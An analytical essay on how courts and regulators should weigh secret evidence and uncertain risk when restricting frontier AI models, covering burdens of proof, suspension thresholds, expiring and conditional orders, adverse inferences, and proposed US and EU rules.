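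The tribunal that hears these appeals, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, reads the secret evidence and hears from special advocates. Reed held that it must still respect the Home Secretary's judgement about how much danger to accept. So the British rule requires deference even from judges who have seen the evidence. Reed also left the commission power to intervene if the Home Secretary made a factual finding without any evidence, or took a view of the evidence that nobody could reasonably hold.

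A British tribunal applying this rule to the Pentagon's decision would probably have let Hegseth decide that the armed forces need a supplier that sets no conditions. It could still have rejected the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, since there was no evidence for it. It would then have had to ask whether Hegseth would have made the same decision without that claim.

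The approach can be harsh. In 2023, the commission found a credible suspicion that Begum had been trafficked to Syria for sexual exploitation, but it dismissed her appeal because it was for the Home Secretary to decide how much weight to give that suspicion. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2024. Critics can fairly question the purpose of an independent tribunal that reads all the evidence, finds an important point in someone's favour and still leaves the result to the minister. Defenders can reply that the tribunal is no better entitled than the minister to decide how much danger the public should accept.

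### How a holder can earn deference

The law gives the party that holds the evidence its responsibility, but that party has to earn deference to its knowledge, and the best way is to make claims that later prove accurate. When secret evidence becomes public, or a reviewer reads it in private, someone should compare it with what the holder said at the time and record the results.

A reviewer needs many such comparisons to justify much trust in the holder. If a reviewer checks ten past claims and all are accurate, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the holder is right more than about 74% of the time. To be equally confident that the holder is right more than 95% of the time, the reviewer would need to find 59 accurate claims in a row. The reviewer should choose which claims to check, because a holder would pick its best ones. The claims should also resemble the new one, since an agency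 with an excellent record on foreign spies may know little about how a language model works.

The Pentagon's record on how Claude works includes one serious error, about interference during operations. Its lawyers dropped the claim, and in May they also sent the D.C. Circuit a letter updating statements in their brief and in a declaration. A party that holds the evidence deserves more trust if it corrects its own errors, especially before an opponent forces it to. But if officials give up their main factual claim and keep the restriction unchanged, a reviewer should ask whether that claim was ever the reason for the restriction.

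Developers can earn deference in the same way. For example, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct an overconfident statement in its 2025 sabotage report. An auditor should trust the company's next unchecked statement less because of the mistake and more because of the correction.

The party that holds the evidence also deserves more deference if the people who assessed the risk had no stake in the result and would be punished for a false statement. Michael's memorandum is weak evidence of an independent assessment because he was negotiating with the company he was assessing. His two court declarations are better evidence, since someone who lies in a declaration risks prosecution. The claim about interference appears in the first declaration but not in the second.

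The party that holds the evidence should also show it to at least one person who can contradict it. The Pentagon could have shown Michael's memorandum to an engineer at Anthropic, or to one of the cloud providers that install Claude on its systems. Either could have told Michael that Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model.

Deference to a quick judgement should also weaken with time. Hegseth acted as a war was beginning, and judges could reasonably have accepted a rough assessment for a few weeks. But the D.C. Circuit ruled almost seven months after he acted, when the Pentagon had had time to test whether ClaudeGov refused the tasks it was worried about.

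## What to decide when the evidence stays insufficient

A judge may read the whole file, question the officials, and have an expert rerun the test, and still have to rule without knowing whether a model is dangerous. If she postpones the decision, a restriction already in force continues, so waiting has the same effect as upholding it.

### Burden, standard and default

The *burden of proof* determines which side has to convince the judge, and the *standard of proof* determines how sure she has to be. The *default* is the outcome if the side with the burden fails to convince her.

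Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. If the government has to show that the model is more likely dangerous than not, it fails, and the restriction is lifted. The restriction is also lifted if the developer has to show that the model is more likely safe than not, because 70% is enough. Shifting the burden of proof alone therefore doesn't change the outcome. But if the developer has to prove safety by clear and convincing evidence, which the reviewer takes to mean 75%, then 70% is too low and the restriction stays.

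A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would make restriction the default. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them for government testing before release, so an untested model would stay off the market. The best argument for this default is that some mistakes are irreversible. A developer that is made to wait unnecessarily loses time and money, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them. The developer also knows the model best, and it would have less reason to look for problems if oversight bodies ruled in its favour whenever the evidence was insufficient.

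A 2024 Senate bill would have set the opposite default, giving the government 90 days to review a model's safeguards with a "presumption of approval", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024). It never became law. The best argument for this default is that officials who win when the evidence is thin have no reason to produce any. An official who wanted to punish a company could do so by submitting little evidence. Nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, so a developer that has to prove safety might never succeed.

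Both arguments assume that whoever can get the evidence should have to produce it. In AI cases, this is a reason to divide the burden of proof. The government should have to support a claim that foreign spies are using a model, and the developer should have to support a claim that its filters stop them. If the government cannot support its claim, it can still win because the filters are weak, but the oversight body should not count the alleged spying in its favor.

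### How small a chance can justify a suspension

Suppose suspending a model for a month causes a loss of 20 units but would prevent a loss of 500 if the danger is real. The suspension is worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real is above 4% (20/500). A judge could be 90% sure that the model is harmless and still have good reason to uphold the suspension.

The weakness is that the holder of the evidence usually also supplies the estimated loss of 500. If officials put the loss at 5,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and at 50,000 it falls to 0.04%. They can therefore justify almost any measure with a large enough secret estimate of harm, without better evidence that the model is dangerous.

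The harm a restriction does to customers is much easier to check than the threat used to justify it. Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, claimed that every day without the model eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). A judge can compare that claim with the company's accounts but may have no way to check an official's secret estimate of a foreign attack.

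She can limit the problem in three ways. She can ask how much of the loss the suspension would prevent. If attackers could do four-fifths of the damage with other models, the suspension averts only 100 units, and the threshold rises to 20%. She can also check whether the officials act as if they believe their figure. If they say the loss would be 50,000, they should want to suspend any comparable model with more than a 0.04% chance of causing it. Finally, she can refuse to credit a loss above some limit until she has seen the evidence for it. With a limit of 1,000, officials could never justify this suspension on a probability below 2%.

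A legislature can also define the harm in advance. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets the minimum harm at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. If the model contributes by helping with a weapon, that help must not be publicly available elsewhere. But the summary sets the threshold at a "foreseeable, material risk" of this harm without giving a probability, so officials could still suspend a model over a very small chance of harm.

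### Suspensions that expire

A short suspension gives officials time to find better evidence. Suppose the judge puts the probability of danger at 6%, just above the 4% threshold, and an expert then runs a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the test indicates danger, the probability rises to 36% and the judge should renew the suspension. If it indicates safety, the probability falls to 0.7% and the judge should end it.

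She should probably also end it if officials find no new evidence within the month. Suppose a real danger would have a 70% chance of producing new evidence in that time, and an imaginary one would have no chance. Finding none then lowers the probability that the danger is real from 6% to 1.9%, which is below the threshold.

In outline, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The two orders could together last 135 days before any renewal, whereas the June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. The deadlines would therefore do more to prevent prolonged restrictions than hasty ones.

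US courts issue expiring orders on limited evidence. In an emergency, a federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once, for the same period. The Commerce Department's temporary denial orders, which cut a company off from American exports, show how an expiry date can fail to limit a restriction. These orders normally last up to 180 days, but the department issued one against the Iranian airline Mahan Air in 2008 and kept renewing it for about fifteen years. Long renewals may be justified, but if renewal is routine, the expiry date does not protect the restricted party.

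A short restriction can also end before a court decides whether it was legal. Legion sued over the June order and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate it (The Next Web, 2026). According to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, the case ended after Anthropic restored access. Similarly, in 2007 the State Department stopped refusing a company's applications to export defence goods, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed the company's appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. When the Commerce Department lifted the June order, it stated that it "reserves the right to reevaluate" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so it could impose a similar order again without a court having ruled on the first. US courts can still hear a dispute that is too brief to review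 in time and likely to recur, but someone has to keep the case going.

### Narrower restrictions

A restriction that covers only the riskiest users or tasks may prevent most of the harm with a much smaller loss. Suppose that blocking only a model's cybersecurity functions causes a loss of 2 units instead of 20 and would avert 400 of the 500 units of harm. This restriction is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.5% (2/400). Suspending the whole model adds a loss of 18 units and averts another 100 units of harm, so the extra step is worthwhile only above 18% (18/100). If the judge puts the chance of danger at 6%, she should choose the narrower restriction, even though the full suspension also passed the original 4% test.

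The Commerce Department later restored some access to Mythos 5 through exemptions to its order against Anthropic, but Mayer Brown notes that these did not cover Fable 5. Ordinary customers therefore still could not use Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards.

Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, an order could cover particular people, uses or means of access, or apply only while specified safeguards are missing. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced a second bill on 23 July in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The House draft of that bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also provides for graduated measures, including slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, and suspending a suspicious account.

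### Release on conditions

A reviewer can also let a restriction end once the developer has done something specific, such as adding a filter or admitting an inspector. The developer then knows what to fix, and the reviewer does not have to settle whether the original danger was real. Lutnick's order lacked such a condition. The FRONTIER Act would require every order to state the criteria for lifting it and any corrective action that would remove the danger.

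The Commerce Department's dealings with ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, show how conditions can work. In 2017, ZTE admitted exporting illegally to Iran, and the department suspended a seven-year ban on its access to American technology as long as it complied with the department's terms. In April 2018, the department imposed the ban, saying ZTE had falsely claimed to have disciplined the employees involved. ZTE's main operations stopped within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, and agreed to replace its leadership and accept compliance monitors chosen by the department.

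The condition mattered because the department asked for proof that ZTE had kept it and the ban could destroy the company. But the ban did not last because it was so severe, and President Trump had publicly promised to get ZTE back into business. A reviewer may be more willing to enforce a condition if the penalty for breaking it is smaller, such as losing one group of customers.

### When the holder refuses to disclose

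An earlier section explained when silence is evidence of bad news. Courts can go further and treat a fact as proved because a party refused to hand over the evidence about it, a legal remedy called an *adverse inference*.

In *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982), foreign insurers argued that a court in Pennsylvania had no jurisdiction over them. The judge ordered them to produce documents about their business there, and they repeatedly failed to, even after he warned them of the consequences. He then treated jurisdiction as established, and the US Supreme Court upheld this. The insurers could no longer dispute jurisdiction, the issue the documents were relevant to, but they could still contest the insurance claim.

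An auditor should limit the inference in the same way. If a developer refuses to hand over deception test results that it has and could safely show, the auditor can assume that the model did badly on those tests, but not that the model can also help make biological weapons.

Governments usually avoid having missing evidence counted against them. A US court that accepts a state secrets claim normally draws no conclusion from the missing evidence. The British rule in *AF (No 3)* is tougher on the government, which had to either disclose more or give up its control order.

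EU law has a milder remedy for companies that claim secrecy without explaining why. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can require a company to justify each claim and describe each redaction. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential, without having to assume that the hidden facts are bad.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown order, but the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. This default favors the wrong party, because officials could keep the order in force by not replying. If the order lapsed when they missed the deadline, they would have a reason to answer.

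### Later audits and penalties

A reviewer who has to trust a company's statement today can make lying risky by arranging for someone to check the statement later. If a false statement is worth 100 units to the company and auditors catch one lie in five, the fine has to be more than 500 units for the company to lose more than it gains from lying, on average.

*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lets the European Commission fine AI model providers for giving misleading answers, whether through negligence or deliberately. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed based on misleading information. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to the text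 of the law on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. The Commission's detailed rules took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether they deter anyone.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the very largest developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for misrepresenting material facts in certain reports. These developers and their licensed evaluators would have to keep the unredacted assessments for five years. If a model that an evaluator had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the evaluator only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

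These penalties apply to developers and evaluators, but not to officials who exaggerate a danger. Audits like the inspector general's review of FBI surveillance applications can partly make up for this if the evidence survives. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve a model's weights and usage records when they receive an order, so an expert could later rerun the test. Officials should also have to preserve the evidence they relied on.

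### Urgency and the right to reply in the EU

The European Commission can act quickly against a general-purpose model, but its rules give the provider more opportunity to respond to a proposed fine than to an emergency measure. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and a *prima facie* finding (one that looks sound at first sight) that the provider broke the AI Act. The regulation sets no expiry date for these measures and no procedure for hearing the provider first, though general EU law may require a hearing.

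If the Commission is considering a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages redacted. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider can normally read the documents on the file without redactions, but may not tell the provider what the documents contain.

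This resembles the special advocate system, except that the provider chooses its own representatives, who can include an engineer. But the right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents or those of national authorities. An intelligence warning from a member state could therefore remain hidden unless the Commission needed it to prove its case.

### Appeals under US export-control law

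A company has fewer protections against a US export-control order. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, anyone directly harmed by the bureau's action can usually appeal to its Under Secretary within 45 days. The appeal must explain precisely why the action is wrong. The Under Secretary may grant or refuse an informal hearing, but must decide the appeal within a "reasonable time" and give written reasons. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

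In June 2026, the Under Secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, who later defended the order before Congress. His boss, Commerce Secretary Lutnick, had signed the order against Anthropic, so the company would have had to ask Kessler to overrule him. It would also have had to argue its case before getting written reasons, because Lutnick's letter gave no facts.

The Under Secretary's decision is final within the department, and courts can review it only on limited grounds. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title exempts most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the law that judges normally use to set aside arbitrary agency decisions. So Anthropic probably could not have asked a judge to examine the June order as the Supreme Court examined the airbag decision in *State Farm*. Courts can usually still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal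 powers, and Legion made the second kind of claim. If a case reaches court, the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone.

### Proposals since June 2026

Anthropic accepted in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statutory process. By the autumn it was circulating a draft law under which, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, even if the department found an imminent risk. The danger would have to be more than $1 billion in damage, or death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

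| Rules | Basis for urgent action | Developer's chance to reply | When the measure ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models (in force) | Apparent breach of the AI Act and an urgent risk of serious damage | At least 21 days before a fine; no set period before an interim measure | No fixed date |
| US export controls (in force) | For the June order, an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Appeal to the Under Secretary within 45 days | When the department lifts it |
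| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time; expedited hearing afterwards | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order, unless renewed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Determination that a serious incident has already happened | Request for reconsideration within 48 hours | No fixed date |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge's finding of imminent risk | Presumably in court, before the judge rules | Not given in published accounts |

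Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold because it would be one of the companies regulated. The June order would have been hard to justify under that threshold on the published evidence. But the proposal addresses a weakness of the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary acts first and has to justify the order only if the developer asks for a hearing. Going to a judge first would take longer, though judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours.

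The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have stopped Lutnick, who instead cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could probably avoid the Act's deadlines by giving the same reason.

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won majorities in both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what form their work on AI will take. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
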